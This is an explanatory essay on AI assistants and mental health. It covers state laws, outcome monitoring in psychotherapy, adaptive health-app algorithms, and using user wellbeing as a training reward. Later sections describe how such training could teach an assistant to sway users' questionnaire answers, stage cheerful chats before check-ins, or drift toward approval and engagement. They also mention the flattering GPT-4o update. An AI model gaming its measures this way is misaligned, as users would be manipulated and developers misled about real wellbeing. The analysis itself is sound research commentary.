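OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a later addition, "safety summaries", which are short notes about earlier warning signs. ChatGPT keeps them for a limited time and uses them in future conversations. OpenAI says safe responses in suicide and self-harm cases improved by 50% in long conversations and by 39% across several conversations, but it gives no starting rates. So far the summaries cover only risks of suicide, self-harm and harm to others, so they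 would not help a man whose grief is slowly turning into depression.

Adults can also name a trusted contact. If monitoring detects a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that OpenAI may notify this person and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. A small trained team then reviews the situation. This is closer to real follow-up than giving the user a phone number, but the user has to set it up beforehand and accept that strangers may review their situation.

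In a test, Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that rates technology for families, found that Claude provided crisis resources when users clearly signaled self-harm but was less reliable at judging when to inform, listen or refer. The test concerned teenagers, whom Anthropic does not allow to use Claude.ai.

### State laws

American states have passed laws on AI therapy and AI companions. Which products a law covers depends largely on whether it defines them by what the company claims or by what the product can do.

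| Law | Main requirement | Does it reach general-purpose assistants? |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois, Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act (2025) | Only licensed professionals may provide therapy, and they may not let AI conduct therapeutic conversations with clients | Probably not, if the company doesn't present the assistant as therapy |
| Nevada, AB 406 (2025) | Companies may not offer AI programmed specifically to provide professional mental-health care, or claim that it can | Mostly not, unless the company makes such a claim |
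| Utah, HB 452 (2025) | Mental-health chatbots must disclose that they are AI, protect users' data and label advertising | Only if people would reasonably take the assistant for a source of therapy |
| New York, AI companion law (2025) | Companions must detect suicidal thoughts, refer users to crisis services and remind them that they are not talking to a human | Possibly, if the assistant remembers users and sustains personal conversations |
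| California, SB 243 (in force since January 2026) | Companion chatbots need a published protocol for suicidal thoughts, including referral to crisis services | Probably, because the definition covers systems capable of meeting social needs over repeated conversations |

These readings are tentative until courts or regulators apply the laws to a product such as ChatGPT. Illinois defines therapy broadly enough to include services that improve a person's mental health, but it exempts self-help material that doesn't claim to be therapy. California exempts chatbots that companies use only for purposes such as customer service, but an assistant that also provides companionship probably wouldn't qualify.

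The therapy laws could make companies refer users too early, since a cautious lawyer may prefer an assistant that refers every sad user. The companion laws address suicidal thoughts but leave grief, loneliness and low mood to the developer. Nepal and colleagues add that current laws don't specify what a chatbot should do when someone refuses a referral. A chatbot that gives the grieving man a crisis number and drops the subject when he declines may therefore comply with the law.

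## Routine outcome monitoring

A slow decline like the grieving man's is easy to miss in conversation, and trained therapists miss such declines too. Routine outcome monitoring means measuring a client's symptoms at regular intervals during therapy and showing the therapist the results, which they can compare with their own impressions.

### Forty therapists and 550 clients

*A lab test and algorithms for identifying clients at risk* (Hannan et al., 2005) compared therapists' predictions with those of a statistical algorithm. According to Michael Lambert's *Progress Feedback and the OQ-System* (2015), 20 trainees and 20 experienced therapists spent three weeks predicting, after each session, whether the client would end therapy worse off than at the start. They knew that about 8% of clients usually do.

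Of the 550 clients, 40 ended therapy worse off. The therapists had predicted this for three clients and were right about one, whose therapist was a trainee. Lambert reports that the algorithm, which used the clients' questionnaire scores, identified 36 of the 40. According to the original abstract, it identified all of them, 85% by the third session.

The comparison favored the algorithm, because researchers defined deterioration by the same questionnaire that the algorithm used, and the therapists could not see the scores. A system that flagged every client would also have caught all 40 cases. Even so, the therapists did poorly, since a base rate of 8% should have led them to expect about 44 cases, not three. Lambert cites a survey in which 90% of therapists placed themselves in the top quarter of their profession and none rated themselves below average. He adds that clients often hide their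 negative reactions, so even an attentive therapist may see few signs of them.

### From questionnaire to alert

Lambert's group began developing its questionnaire, the OQ-45, in 1992. Before each session, the client spends about five minutes rating 45 statements about the past week, such as "I feel blue", from 0 to 4. According to *A Retrospective Review of the Clinical Significance of the Outcome Questionnaire (OQ)*, 25 items cover distress, 11 cover relationships and 9 cover roles such as work. Totals range from 0 to 180, and higher scores are worse. People not in treatment average about 45 and outpatients about 81. Lambert treats 63 or below as the normal range and a change of 14 points as reliable.

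Software then compares the score with an expected recovery curve, which shows how earlier clients with the same starting score typically progressed. If the client's score is too far above the curve, the therapist gets an alert that the client is "not on track". The client then fills in a second, 40-item questionnaire on four possible causes: the relationship with the therapist, motivation, support from other people, and recent events. The therapist sees which answers were unusually low, along with suggestions for what to try.

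Here is an invented client over six sessions:

| Session | His score | Expected score | Alert if above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84 | 84 | – |
| 2 | 82 | 79 | 92 |
| 3 | 87 | 76 | 90 |
| 4 | 93 | 74 | 89 |
| 5 | 86 | 72 | 88 |
| 6 | 76 | 71 | 87 |

At session 3 he is 11 points above the curve, which is within the normal spread. The alert comes at session 4, when his score is only nine points worse than at the start. That is too little to count as reliable deterioration, so his therapist has time to act. His answers to the second questionnaire show that he sees no point in the diary of negative thoughts she asked him to keep. When she asks about this, he says his real worry is losing his apartment. They drop the diary and plan a conversation with his landlord, and by session 6 his score is 76.

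The change of plan may have helped the client, but his score might have fallen anyway. Alerts tend to come when a score is unusually high, which is partly due to chance, so the next score is likely to be lower. Only a comparison with similar clients whose therapists got no alert can show whether alerts help.

Lambert describes a real case in which a client was off track because of a problem outside therapy. A student who was soon to be married kept asking her therapist, an older man, what he thought of wedding gowns. He thought she was avoiding her fears about marriage. After an alert and a low score for social support, he realized that her parents disapproved of the groom and that her mother answered every request for advice by raising doubts. He suggested a joint session with the parents. Lambert reports that about a third of off-track clients have problems within therapy, a third outside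 it, and a third both.

### What the trials found

Lambert, a partner in the company that sells the system, lists 12 trials of it, with effect sizes for off-track clients ranging from 0.12 to 0.75. Feedback made little difference to clients who were already doing well. In a combined analysis of six trials from his group, feedback with the second questionnaire cut deterioration among off-track clients from 20.1% to 5.5% and raised the share with a good outcome from 22.3% to 55.5%.

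Those figures also show that without feedback, only about one in five flagged clients deteriorated, but fewer than one in four did well. An alert is therefore a weak predictor of harm but a fairly good sign that the therapy is not working.

The best single test outside Lambert's group is *Feedback-informed treatment versus usual psychological treatment for depression and anxiety* (Delgadillo, de Jong and colleagues, 2018), which randomized 77 therapists who treated 2,233 patients in eight English health service organizations. All therapists could see charts of their patients' PHQ-9 and GAD-7 scores. Those in the feedback group also saw the range expected for similar patients, and a red signal when symptoms rose above it. These therapists had a day's training in discussing the signal with the patient and then a supervisor.

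Reliable deterioration occurred in 4.2% of the feedback group and 7.2% of the control group. Among off-track patients, the rates were 6.5% and 11.1%. The effect size for depression in these patients was 0.23, but this seems to compare only final scores, and the feedback patients had started about a point lower. The difference is a little under one PHQ-9 point in the trial's statistical model, which adjusts for starting scores.

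The system flagged 58% of patients at least once. The expected range covered 80% of similar patients, so about 10% would score above it at any session. More would score above it at least once over several sessions and two questionnaires.

The review *Using progress feedback to improve outcomes and reduce drop-out* (De Jong, Conijn and colleagues, 2021) analyzed 58 studies with 21,699 patients. The Cochrane review *Routine use of patient reported outcome measures (PROMs) for improving treatment* (Kendrick, El-Gohary and colleagues, 2016) pooled 12 randomized trials with 3,696 patients. The table gives effect sizes in favor of feedback.

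| Evidence | All clients | Off-track clients |
|---|---|---|
| Delgadillo and colleagues, depression | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| Delgadillo and colleagues, anxiety | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| De Jong and colleagues | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| Kendrick and colleagues | 0.07 (not significant) | 0.22 |

An effect of 0.15 is small. A randomly chosen client with feedback would have a better result than a randomly chosen client without it about 54% of the time. De Jong and colleagues also found slightly lower dropout with feedback (20.9% against 24.5%), but no significant effect on deterioration in the 26 studies that reported it. Only four studies followed clients after treatment, and their combined result was not significant.

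Kendrick and colleagues found insufficient evidence to support routine monitoring. They judged every trial to be at high risk of bias, and about 30% of participants were missing from the analyses. The Cochrane estimate has a 95% interval from −0.01 to 0.16, which includes 0.15, so it is compatible with the 2021 review's estimate even though the two conclusions sound very different. Feedback probably helps a little on average, and Lambert's early results were probably unusually good.

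### Why the results differ

The effect of feedback depends heavily on what the therapist receives, and collecting and charting scores seems to achieve almost nothing by itself. In the 2021 review, the effect for off-track clients was 0.36 when therapists got help finding the cause, 0.12 when they got only a comparison with the expected curve, and 0.04 when they got only raw scores. *Using feedback from patient reported outcome measures* likewise found that feedback works better when it is formal and structured.

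Therapists also have to use the feedback. De Jong and colleagues describe a Dutch trial in which only half of the therapists used it, and only those therapists' clients benefited. They may have been better therapists anyway. However, *Progress feedback narrows the gap between more and less effective therapists*, an analysis of six trials with 131 therapists, suggests that feedback can partly make up for differences in skill.

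A more troubling explanation is that the questionnaire inflates the effect. In most trials, the form that the therapist saw during treatment was also the measure of success. The 2021 review found an effect of 0.19 in such studies, but only 0.08 in studies that added an independent measure. Clients may give kinder answers on a form their therapist will read, or therapists may concentrate on whatever the form covers. In either case, more than half of the apparent benefit could be a change in questionnaire scores and not in the client's life, even though nobody in these trials was trying to cheat or was paid for a good score.

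Feedback can also do harm. Delgadillo and colleagues cite a study in which feedback may have worsened results for off-track patients with certain personality disorders. Patients may be discouraged to learn that they are doing worse than expected, especially if nothing changes afterwards.

### When the score becomes a target

NHS Talking Therapies, the English service in which Delgadillo and colleagues ran their trial, collects symptom scores at every session, so its data are unusually complete. The trial lacked final scores for only 4.4% of patients. For many years, the service has also had a national target that at least half of the patients who finish treatment recover. A patient counts as recovered if they started at or above the cut-off on at least one scale, usually 10 on the PHQ-9 or 8 on the GAD-7, and finished below the cut-off on both.

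A patient with depression but little anxiety who goes from 10 to 9 on the PHQ-9 counts as recovered, although a one-point change is well within measurement error. Someone who goes from 24 to 12 does not count as recovered, despite a very large improvement. A manager who cared only about the target would prefer patients who start just above the cut-off.

The service could also inflate its recovery rate by choosing when to end treatment. If a patient's true score stays at 12 and each reading has a standard error of 2.4 points, the chance that any one reading is 9 or lower is about 15%. Over six sessions, the chance of at least one such reading is about 62% if the errors are independent. A therapist who ended treatment at the first low score would record many recoveries among patients who had not changed.

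Some therapists have complained of pressure to produce recoveries, but no one can tell from the published rates how often this distorts the figures. In 2024 the NHS moved to targets for reliable improvement and reliable recovery, which require a change larger than measurement error. Under these rules, a fall in score from 24 to 12 counts as an improvement, while a fall from 10 to 9 counts as neither improvement nor recovery. These targets are a better measure, though a service can still improve its figures by choosing easier patients or a convenient last session.

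In the United States, Medicare is tying payments to patients' outcome scores. Healthcare Economist's *P4P Value-Based Purchasing* (2026) describes ACCESS, a ten-year pilot starting in July 2026 that pays organizations for managing chronic conditions, including depression and anxiety. Hindustan Times reports that companies with mental-health chatbots, such as Headspace, can take part. Manatt's *ACCESS Unlocked* lists the measures for depression and anxiety as improvement on the PHQ-9 or GAD-7, plus an assessment of daily functioning.

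Mondaq's *CMS ACCESS Model Update* gives modest rates of $180 per patient for the first year and $90 for the next. Medicare pays 80% of that and the patient pays the rest. Medicare withholds half of its share until it assesses the results after 12 months, which puts about $72 of the first year's payment at risk. The final amount depends on the proportion of an organization's patients who meet their targets, according to Moss Adams (2026).

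This scheme could pay an organization for natural recovery, like the improvement that Therabot's waitlist group made without treatment. Medicare can at least check for this, because CMS may randomly assign a small share of applicants to a control group that keeps its usual care, according to its *ACCESS Technical Frequently Asked Questions*. The first full year of results cannot arrive before the summer of 2027.

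### Monitoring an assistant's users

The nearest feature in a general-purpose assistant is probably ChatGPT's safety summaries, but these record warning signs in conversations, not measured symptoms. Companies that offer chatbots through ACCESS will have to collect scores anyway, so they could add expected curves and alerts. No published trial seems to have tested an assistant that does this, and the results with therapists may not apply to unsupervised software.

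Users should answer the questionnaire themselves, after choosing to take part. Inferring their mood from their messages could mislead, since someone can write cheerful work emails while badly depressed. For people with no known disorder, the WHO-5 would be a better start than a depression scale. Asking every two weeks is frequent enough, since the WHO-5 and PHQ-9 both cover the previous two weeks. The developer should also send the questions to people who have stopped using the assistant.

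The expected curve is harder to build. A curve based on the assistant's own users shows how a user compares with other users. If the assistant slowed everybody's recovery, the curve would be flatter and nobody would appear off track, so detecting the slowdown would require a comparison group.

An alert should change what the assistant does next, since raw scores alone helped therapists so little. Suppose the woman who discusses her breakup every evening has reported lower wellbeing for six weeks while similar people have improved. The assistant could write: "Your score has dropped at each of your last three check-ins. I may be going about this the wrong way. Are these conversations helping, or has something else happened?" It could then ask about the four areas covered by Lambert's second questionnaire. If she says the conversations are the same every night, it can suggest a different approach.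 If she has lost her job, she may need practical help. If the next check-in is no better, the assistant should suggest seeing a doctor and offer to summarize the scores for the appointment.

The last item of the PHQ-9 covers thoughts of death or self-harm, so a developer that uses it must be ready to respond to that answer immediately, at any hour, without waiting for a curve of the user's scores. But if an assistant interrupted 58% of its users, the share of patients the English system flagged, many would learn to ignore the alerts.

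In routine outcome monitoring, the score informs someone's judgment about what to do, rather than directly rewarding or punishing each sentence. When the client in the example reached 93, his therapist looked for a cause instead of concluding that everything she had said since session 3 was wrong. For many clients, the cause lies outside the therapy. A training algorithm that lowered the reward for every reply before a bad score would penalize the assistant for events like the landlord's letter. It would also give the assistant a reason to influence how users fill in the form, which is a much larger risk than a client answering generously to be kind to a therapist.

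Users would need to agree to monitoring separately from the terms of service, and they should not lose any features if they refuse. Before the first question, they should know who can see their answers, what an alert will trigger, and whether a person might contact them. The developer should store scores apart from conversations, keep them out of advertising systems, and delete them after a set period or whenever the user asks. Using the scores to train a model should require separate consent because it is a different purpose. An employer or insurer that pays for the assistant should receive at most figures for large groups, because people will report that they are doing well if they fear their manager will see a bad score.

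## Health apps that learn from outcomes

In outcome monitoring, a therapist reads the score and decides what to change. Researchers have also built health apps in which an algorithm makes that decision. The apps use measured results to learn when to suggest a walk, when to send a message about toothbrushing, or how long a therapist should spend on the phone with a patient in pain. An action that helps in the next half hour can make later actions less effective. The apps' designers had to deal with this problem, which also affects AI assistants.

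### The micro-randomized trial

A micro-randomized trial randomizes each participant many times, so it can show whether a suggestion to walk works better at lunchtime than after dinner, or whether it still works in the fifth week. An ordinary trial randomizes each person once, for example to an app or a waitlist, so it can test only the app as a whole.

*Efficacy of Contextually Tailored Suggestions for Physical Activity* (Klasnja, Smith and colleagues, 2018) reports a six-week micro-randomized trial with 44 adults. The trial tested HeartSteps, an app that encourages inactive people to walk. *The Micro-Randomized Trial for Developing Digital Interventions* (Qian, Walton and colleagues, 2021) uses HeartSteps to explain the parts of this trial design.

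Decision points are the times when the app might act. The HeartSteps team first planned one for every waking minute, but earlier data showed that people's step counts varied most around commutes, lunch, mid-afternoon and the end of dinner. Each participant therefore chose five times of day, which gave 210 decision points over 42 days.

A person is available at a decision point if a prompt would be safe and make sense. HeartSteps sent nothing when the phone's sensors suggested that the person was driving or already walking, or when the person had turned prompts off. Researchers leave these moments out of the analysis because, as *Sample Size Calculations for Micro-randomized Trials in mHealth* (2015) explains, they are not interested in the effect of a prompt on people who should not receive it.

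At all other decision points, the app randomly suggested a walk of a few minutes (30% probability), suggested standing up and moving briefly (30%), or sent nothing (40%). This meant about three suggestions a day. The researchers wanted people to see two a day, but in pilot testing participants had missed about one a day because their phones were in a bag or coat pocket.

The proximal outcome is what researchers measure soon after the prompt. In HeartSteps, it was the number of steps a wristband recorded in the next 30 minutes. Five minutes would have given people too little time to act, and an hour would have included too much unrelated walking. The distal outcome is the lasting result the prompts are meant to support, which for HeartSteps was long-term physical activity.

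Researchers estimate the average effect of a prompt as:

β = E[ E(Y | A = 1, H, I = 1) − E(Y | A = 0, H, I = 1) | I = 1 ]

Here E means an average and Y is the proximal outcome. A is 1 if the app sent a prompt and 0 if it didn't, and I is 1 if the person was available. H is everything recorded about the person up to that moment, including earlier prompts. β is the average difference in the proximal outcome between prompting and not prompting when the person was available. *Assessing Time-Varying Causal Effect Moderation in Mobile Health* (Boruvka, Almirall and colleagues, 2016) gives the formal definition, which accounts for the fact that earlier prompts may have changed the person's current situation.

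The estimated effect of a prompt depends on how often the app has been sending them. Qian and colleagues compare a schedule of one prompt every other day with one of four prompts a day. The same message could have a large effect on the first schedule and none on the second, because people who get four prompts a day may have stopped paying attention.

Each participant supplies many moments with and without a prompt, so a small group can provide a lot of information. Together, the 44 participants had up to 9,240 decision points. According to *Practical Considerations for Data Collection and Management in Mobile Health Micro-randomized Trials* (2018), the team chose a sample size that would give it an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.1 standard deviations, assuming people were available 70% of the time.

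### More steps at first

Without a suggestion, participants took an average of 253 steps in the half hour after a decision point. The table shows how many more they took after a suggestion.

| Suggestion | Average over six weeks | At the start of the study |
|---|---|---|
| Either kind | +35 steps (14%, p = 0.06) | +167 steps (66%) |
| Walking | +59 steps (24%, p = 0.02) | +271 steps (107%) |

The suggestions to stand up and move briefly had no detectable effect. The walking suggestions had a clear effect at the start, but it declined over time. Together, the two kinds of suggestion had an effect of 66% at first and 14% on average. If the decline was steady, the effect would have reached zero after about four weeks. A one-week trial would therefore have made the app look much more effective than it was.

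A later trial found a similar decline that lasted in one group of users but not in another. HealthDay's *Tailored Texts May Increase Physical Activity in Patients With CVD* describes six months of text messages to 108 people in cardiac rehabilitation. Among Fitbit users, a text increased steps in the following hour by 17% during the first 30 days and had no effect after that. Among Apple Watch users, the effect disappeared after the first month but returned at 6% in the last two months.

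Two common explanations for such a decline are habituation and burden. Habituation means people respond less to something they encounter often, and may eventually stop noticing it. Burden is the effort and irritation of being interrupted, which can lead people to ignore the app or delete it. Sending fewer prompts can reduce both, so Qian and colleagues advise using the fewest that achieve the desired effect.

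A good proximal result also doesn't guarantee a good distal one. Qian and colleagues point out that the proximal effect may be too weak to matter, or people may compensate, for example by walking after a suggestion and walking less in the evening. Even if nobody compensated, three suggestions a day at 35 extra steps each would add only about 100 steps. *Distal Causal Excursion Effects* (2025) gives a statistical method for estimating how prompts in a micro-randomized trial affect the distal outcome.

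### A bandit that decides when to prompt

HeartSteps used fixed probabilities throughout its first trial, and the researchers analyzed the data afterwards. A learning version changes the probabilities as results come in. The simplest kind is a bandit algorithm, named after slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". A gambler facing several machines wants to play the one that pays best, but can only find out which one that is by trying the others too. A contextual bandit also uses the person's circumstances, such as whether they are at home or at work.

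Thompson sampling is one way to balance trying things out against using what already seems to work. The algorithm assigns a probability to each plausible value of a prompt's effect. It sends the prompt with a probability equal to the chance that the effect is positive. When there is little evidence, it often tries both sending and not sending the prompt. As evidence accumulates, it chooses the better option more often.

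Suppose the algorithm starts with the belief that a suggestion adds 20 steps, with a standard deviation of 40. On a bell curve, the chance that the true effect is above zero is 69%, so the algorithm sends a suggestion 69% of the time. After some weeks, one user's data point to an effect of 60 steps, with a standard error that is also 40. Both sources of information are equally precise, so the new estimate is halfway between them:

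New mean = (20 + 60) / 2 = 40 steps

New standard deviation = 40 / √2 ≈ 28 steps

The chance of a positive effect is now 92%, and the algorithm would send a suggestion at nearly every opportunity. This is a mistake if each suggestion makes the user less responsive to the next. A standard bandit can't account for that because it optimizes only the immediate reward, which here is the number of steps in the next half hour.

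### Charging a prompt for its later effects

In *Personalized HeartSteps*, Liao, Greenewald and colleagues (2019) changed the algorithm to deal with this problem. They designed the new version for a 90-day trial with people whose blood pressure was slightly high, and based its starting estimates on data from 37 participants in the first trial.

They first gave the algorithm a running measure of how many suggestions a person had recently received, which they call the dosage:

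new dosage = 0.95 × old dosage + 1 if the app has sent a suggestion since the last decision point

With five decision points a day, a suggestion loses half its weight in just under three days. In the first trial, suggestions seemed to work less well when the recent dosage was high, and people also walked less later on.

Each night, the algorithm uses a simple model to estimate the total future reward if it sends a suggestion at a given dosage and if it sends nothing. The difference is the penalty:

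penalty = γ × (future reward after sending nothing − future reward after sending a suggestion)

The discount rate γ determines how much later rewards count. The algorithm then sends a suggestion with a probability equal to the chance that its immediate effect is greater than the penalty, instead of greater than zero. Liao and colleagues also kept this probability between 10% and 80%, so that the algorithm would keep learning if the person changed and researchers could analyze the data.

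For the user in the example, whose estimated effect is 40 steps with a standard deviation of 28, invented penalties would have these results:

| Penalty | Chance that the effect is greater | Probability of sending a suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| 0 steps | 92% | 80% |
| 30 steps | 64% | 64% |
| 60 steps | 24% | 24% |
| 90 steps | 4% | 10% |

The real algorithm uses the logarithm of the step count, but the principle is the same. A suggestion that would probably lead to a walk now may still not be worth sending to someone who has already received many suggestions this week.

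This method assumes that a suggestion affects the future only by raising the dosage, but someone might also discover a pleasant route through a suggestion and keep using it. Liao and colleagues accept the simplification because step counts are noisy, and an algorithm designed to learn every possible delayed effect would be too slow to help anyone within 90 days. They chose settings such as γ by testing candidates in simulations based on the first trial, so how well the penalty works depends on how accurate those simulations are.

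The team behind Oralytics, an app that encourages people to brush their teeth, instead included a penalty for later effects in the reward. Each user has an electric toothbrush with sensors, and the app can send a message before the morning and evening brushing times. Some messages offer the chance to win a gift for oneself or a charity, while others give feedback or information. *Designing Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Digital Interventions* (2022) describes a plan for about 70 users over ten weeks, with 140 decision times each.

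Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Design For An Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm Supporting Oral Self-Care*, designed a reward that rises with the quality of brushing and falls with the burden on the user. With this reward, a simple algorithm can learn to limit its messages without having to predict their future effects. But someone has to decide how large the penalty for burden should be relative to the reward for good brushing. If the penalty is too small, the app sends too many messages, and if it is too large, the app hardly ever sends one. The team compared settings in a simulation before using the algorithm with real users. Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial*, report that they had deployed it in a registered trial and planned a randomized second phase for spring 2025.

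In both apps, the designers already expected too many prompts to cause harm and built that expectation into the algorithm. An algorithm that used only outcomes from the next half hour or the next brushing could not have detected this harm.

### Deciding how much therapy a patient needs

Piette, Newman and colleagues (2022) applied reinforcement learning, a family of methods that learn from rewards, to psychotherapy in *Patient-Centered Pain Care Using Artificial Intelligence and Mobile Health Tools*. They randomly assigned 278 patients with chronic back pain to one of two forms of cognitive behavioral therapy, which helps people change thoughts and habits that make pain more disabling.

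Therapists offered the comparison group ten 45-minute phone sessions. Patients in the other group reported their progress in a daily automated call. The algorithm used these reports to recommend whether the next contact should be a 45-minute call with the therapist, a 15-minute call, or an automated message with the therapist's feedback. The trial's protocol, also titled *Patient-Centered Pain Care Using Artificial Intelligence and Mobile Health Tools*, explains that some patients improve after a few sessions and others need much more, so a standard course gives some people too much therapy and others too little. The protocol's daily measure of progress was the patient's pedometer step count.

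The main outcome was the Roland Morris Disability Questionnaire, which scores how far back pain limits everyday activities. After three months, the algorithm group's average was 0.72 points lower (better) than the comparison group's, as Healio (2022) reports. The researchers concluded that the new approach was noninferior, meaning not worse by more than a margin set in advance. DocWire News' *Study* gives the results at six months:

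| Result | Algorithm group | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Meaningful improvement in disability | 37% | 19% |
| Meaningful improvement in pain intensity | 29% | 17% |

The algorithm group also used less than half as much therapist time. In a health service with too few therapists, the saved hours could go to patients who would otherwise get no therapy.

The trial doesn't show how much the learning contributed. The algorithm group also had daily calls about their progress, which may have helped by themselves. No third group received the same mix of contacts under a simple rule, such as "shorten the calls once the patient is walking more", and such a rule might have worked equally well. Patients could also have influenced the system if they realized that reporting poor progress might get them a longer call.

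The algorithm chose the type of contact, while a human therapist decided what to say in the live calls. This limited the harm a poor choice by the algorithm could do. A patient who received a 15-minute call when she needed 45 minutes still spoke to a professional, who could notice that something was wrong.

### From a few actions to countless sentences

A general-purpose assistant differs from these systems both in what it chooses and in what it finds out afterwards.

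| System | What it chooses among | What it learns from | When the result arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalized HeartSteps | Sending a walking suggestion or not | Steps recorded by a wristband | 30 minutes later |
| Oralytics | Sending a message or not | Brushing recorded by a toothbrush | At the next brushing |
| Chronic pain trial | Three types of contact | Daily reports of progress | Within days |
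| General-purpose assistant | Countless possible replies | Mostly ratings of replies | During the conversation, if at all |

An algorithm that chooses among two or three actions can try each one dozens of times with the same person. An assistant can't do this with its replies because, even if it had only ten sensible choices for each of 20 words, it could write 10²⁰ different ones. Preference training addresses this with a reward model, which generalizes from rated replies to similar new ones.

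The health apps also nearly always get the outcome data they need. In the pain trial, the algorithm had enough data for a decision 94% of the time, according to Healio. Those patients had agreed to treatment and expected a daily call. Someone who asks an AI assistant about her marriage may not come back, or may come back with an unrelated question, so the assistant may get no information about the outcome.

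Sensors are also harder to influence than opinions. Liao and colleagues note that a wristband can mistake hand movements for steps, but HeartSteps' messages cannot make it record a walk the user didn't take. When an assistant asks users how they feel after an hour of conversation, the conversation itself may have affected their answers.

Researchers have begun to apply the micro-randomized design to language models. *Tailored Behavior-Change Messaging for Physical Activity* (2025) describes a 30-day study in which participants receive one motivational message a day. Each day, the study randomly assigns each participant to one of five systems, including a language model alone, a contextual bandit alone and a combination of the two. The combination is appealing because a bandit could learn which of a few kinds of message works while the language model writes the words. Participants also report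 their mood and stress daily, but the systems don't use these reports to choose among messages in real time.

That design suits a daily message better than an open conversation, but developers could adapt it by randomizing one specific behavior. Suppose an assistant's users agree to join a study of evening conversations about loneliness. When a user finishes describing the day, which is the decision point, the assistant either suggests a particular person to contact or continues without that suggestion, with equal probability. The proximal outcome is whether the user has spoken to a friend or relative by the next evening, and the distal outcome is wellbeing on the WHO-5 after three months. With 300 users and 30 evenings each, the study would have up to 9,000 decision points, about as many as HeartSteps.

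Availability would matter even more than it did in HeartSteps. If the user mentions suicidal thoughts or a violent partner, the assistant should respond to the danger, and whether it offers help should not be randomized. The researchers would also leave out users who have said they have nobody to call.

Such a study could show whether the suggestion works, for whom, and whether people get tired of it. It would be less informative about behaviors whose benefits come late. In HeartSteps, a prompt helped at first but might do harm later, so the algorithm needed a penalty for the delayed harm. A hard question in therapy can make someone feel worse at first and help later, and an algorithm rewarded only for the next day's mood would learn to stop asking such questions. It would need a bonus for delayed benefits, and setting that bonus would require data from people followed for weeks or months.

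Some questions also call for randomizing people only once. Qian and colleagues describe BariFit, a program for people who have had weight-loss surgery. Its researchers wanted to know whether an occasional day without a step goal would lead to more walking over four months, so they assigned each person to one policy for the whole study. An assistant's general manner should be tested the same way. If researchers switched it between warm and distant from day to day, they could measure the effect on each day's conversation, but not the effect of spending months with either version.

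## Wellbeing as an evaluation and training signal

A developer could give some people a warm assistant and others a distant one for several months, then compare the wellbeing of the two groups. It could use the result to decide which version to release, and keep measuring after release to catch problems. It could also make users' later wellbeing a reward, so that training reinforces whatever raised it.

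### Testing, monitoring and rewarding

Tests before a release and monitoring afterwards find different faults. *A Principle-based Framework for the Development and Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Winslow, Shreibati and colleagues, 2025) describes an experimental Google chatbot that answered Fitbit owners' questions about their sleep, activity and heart rate. Google tested it internally, then released it in stages to more than 13,000 people who had agreed to try it, which exposed problems that the early tests had missed. The framework rates answers on safety, helpfulness, accuracy, relevance and personalization, but these ratings don't measure whether users slept better.

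Errors in a measure do the most damage when it is used for training. Suppose people score two points higher on a wellbeing questionnaire if they fill it in just after a cheerful chat. A tester who knows this can allow for it, but training on the score would teach the assistant to produce more cheerful chats before questionnaires, because they raise the reward whether or not wellbeing improves.

A measure also becomes less useful as a test once a developer has trained on it, as happened with thumbs-up ratings in the GPT-4o update of April 2025. A developer who trained on the WHO-5 would need another way to find out whether users were better off.

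### The argument for training on outcomes

The case for rewarding an assistant for its users' wellbeing has four premises:

1. Users' approval is a poor proxy for their wellbeing.
2. Developers can measure wellbeing.
3. They can trace changes in wellbeing to what the assistant did.
4. Training the assistant to raise the measure will improve users' lives.

The evidence supports a weaker version of the first premise. Users' approval is somewhat informative about whether they improve, and is unreliable mainly when they can't yet see the consequences of a reply. This is a good reason to add another signal, but not to stop collecting ratings.

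Developers can measure the wellbeing of groups reasonably well with existing questionnaires, but measurement error makes one person's score much less reliable. Scales for positive feelings and for depression can also give different results, as they did for Flourish, so rewarding one would train a different assistant from rewarding the other.

### The size of the measurement problem

The third premise is harder to satisfy. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, even making a model relationship-seeking barely affected users' emotional and social health, so a developer comparing two versions of an assistant should expect small differences in wellbeing.

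Small differences can still matter. If an update lowered everyone's wellbeing by 0.05 standard deviations, the share of people below the previous 10th percentile would rise from 10% to about 10.9%. Among 500 million users, that is about 4.5 million more people.

The number of people needed in each group of a trial is approximately:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

Here d is the difference to detect, in standard deviations. The 1.96 sets the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, and the 0.84 gives the trial 80% power, or an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. For d = 0.05, n is about 6,300 per group, or 12,600 people in all. If only one user in five answers the follow-up, the developer has to enroll about 31,500 per group, and those who answer may differ from those who don't. If the developer also measures everyone at the start, and first and last scores correlate at 0.7, adjusting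 for the first score cuts n roughly in half, to 3,200.

A company with hundreds of millions of users could run such a trial, but the result would show only which version was better for people, not which replies made the difference. Computer scientists call this the credit-assignment problem. If a woman exchanges 200 messages with an assistant about her breakup and scores badly on a wellbeing measure a month later, the cause might be one careless reply, the general tone, or the loss of her job. An algorithm given only the final score has to penalize every reply equally.

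Suppose the advantage of 0.05 comes from 50 replies that contribute 0.001 each. Detecting the effect of a single reply would then take 2,500 times as many people, or nearly 16 million per group. A training algorithm can learn from patterns across many conversations without establishing the effect of each reply, but the data are just as noisy. Anderson and colleagues warn that when feedback is this sparse, training drifts toward whatever signal is plentiful, which in practice means approval and engagement.

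### Three ways to build the signal

Anderson and colleagues propose three kinds of training signal, which differ greatly in cost. Their example is a user who keeps asking whether someone is losing interest in him. Answering "They're probably just busy" is reasonable once, but repeating it for weeks can keep him from facing the situation. A rater who sees one reply at a time would not mark it down.

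The easiest signal to collect is a score for each reply, based on features that psychologists associate with wellbeing. A grader could check whether the reply helps the user live with not knowing, invites him to consider the other person's view, and comforts him without endorsing his interpretation. This gives the training algorithm a reward for every reply and requires no follow-up with the user, but it assumes that these features help, which needs separate evidence.

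A more expensive option is to train a second model, a value model, to predict the eventual outcome from an unfinished conversation. Each reply then earns the change in the prediction:

reward for a reply = prediction after it − prediction before it

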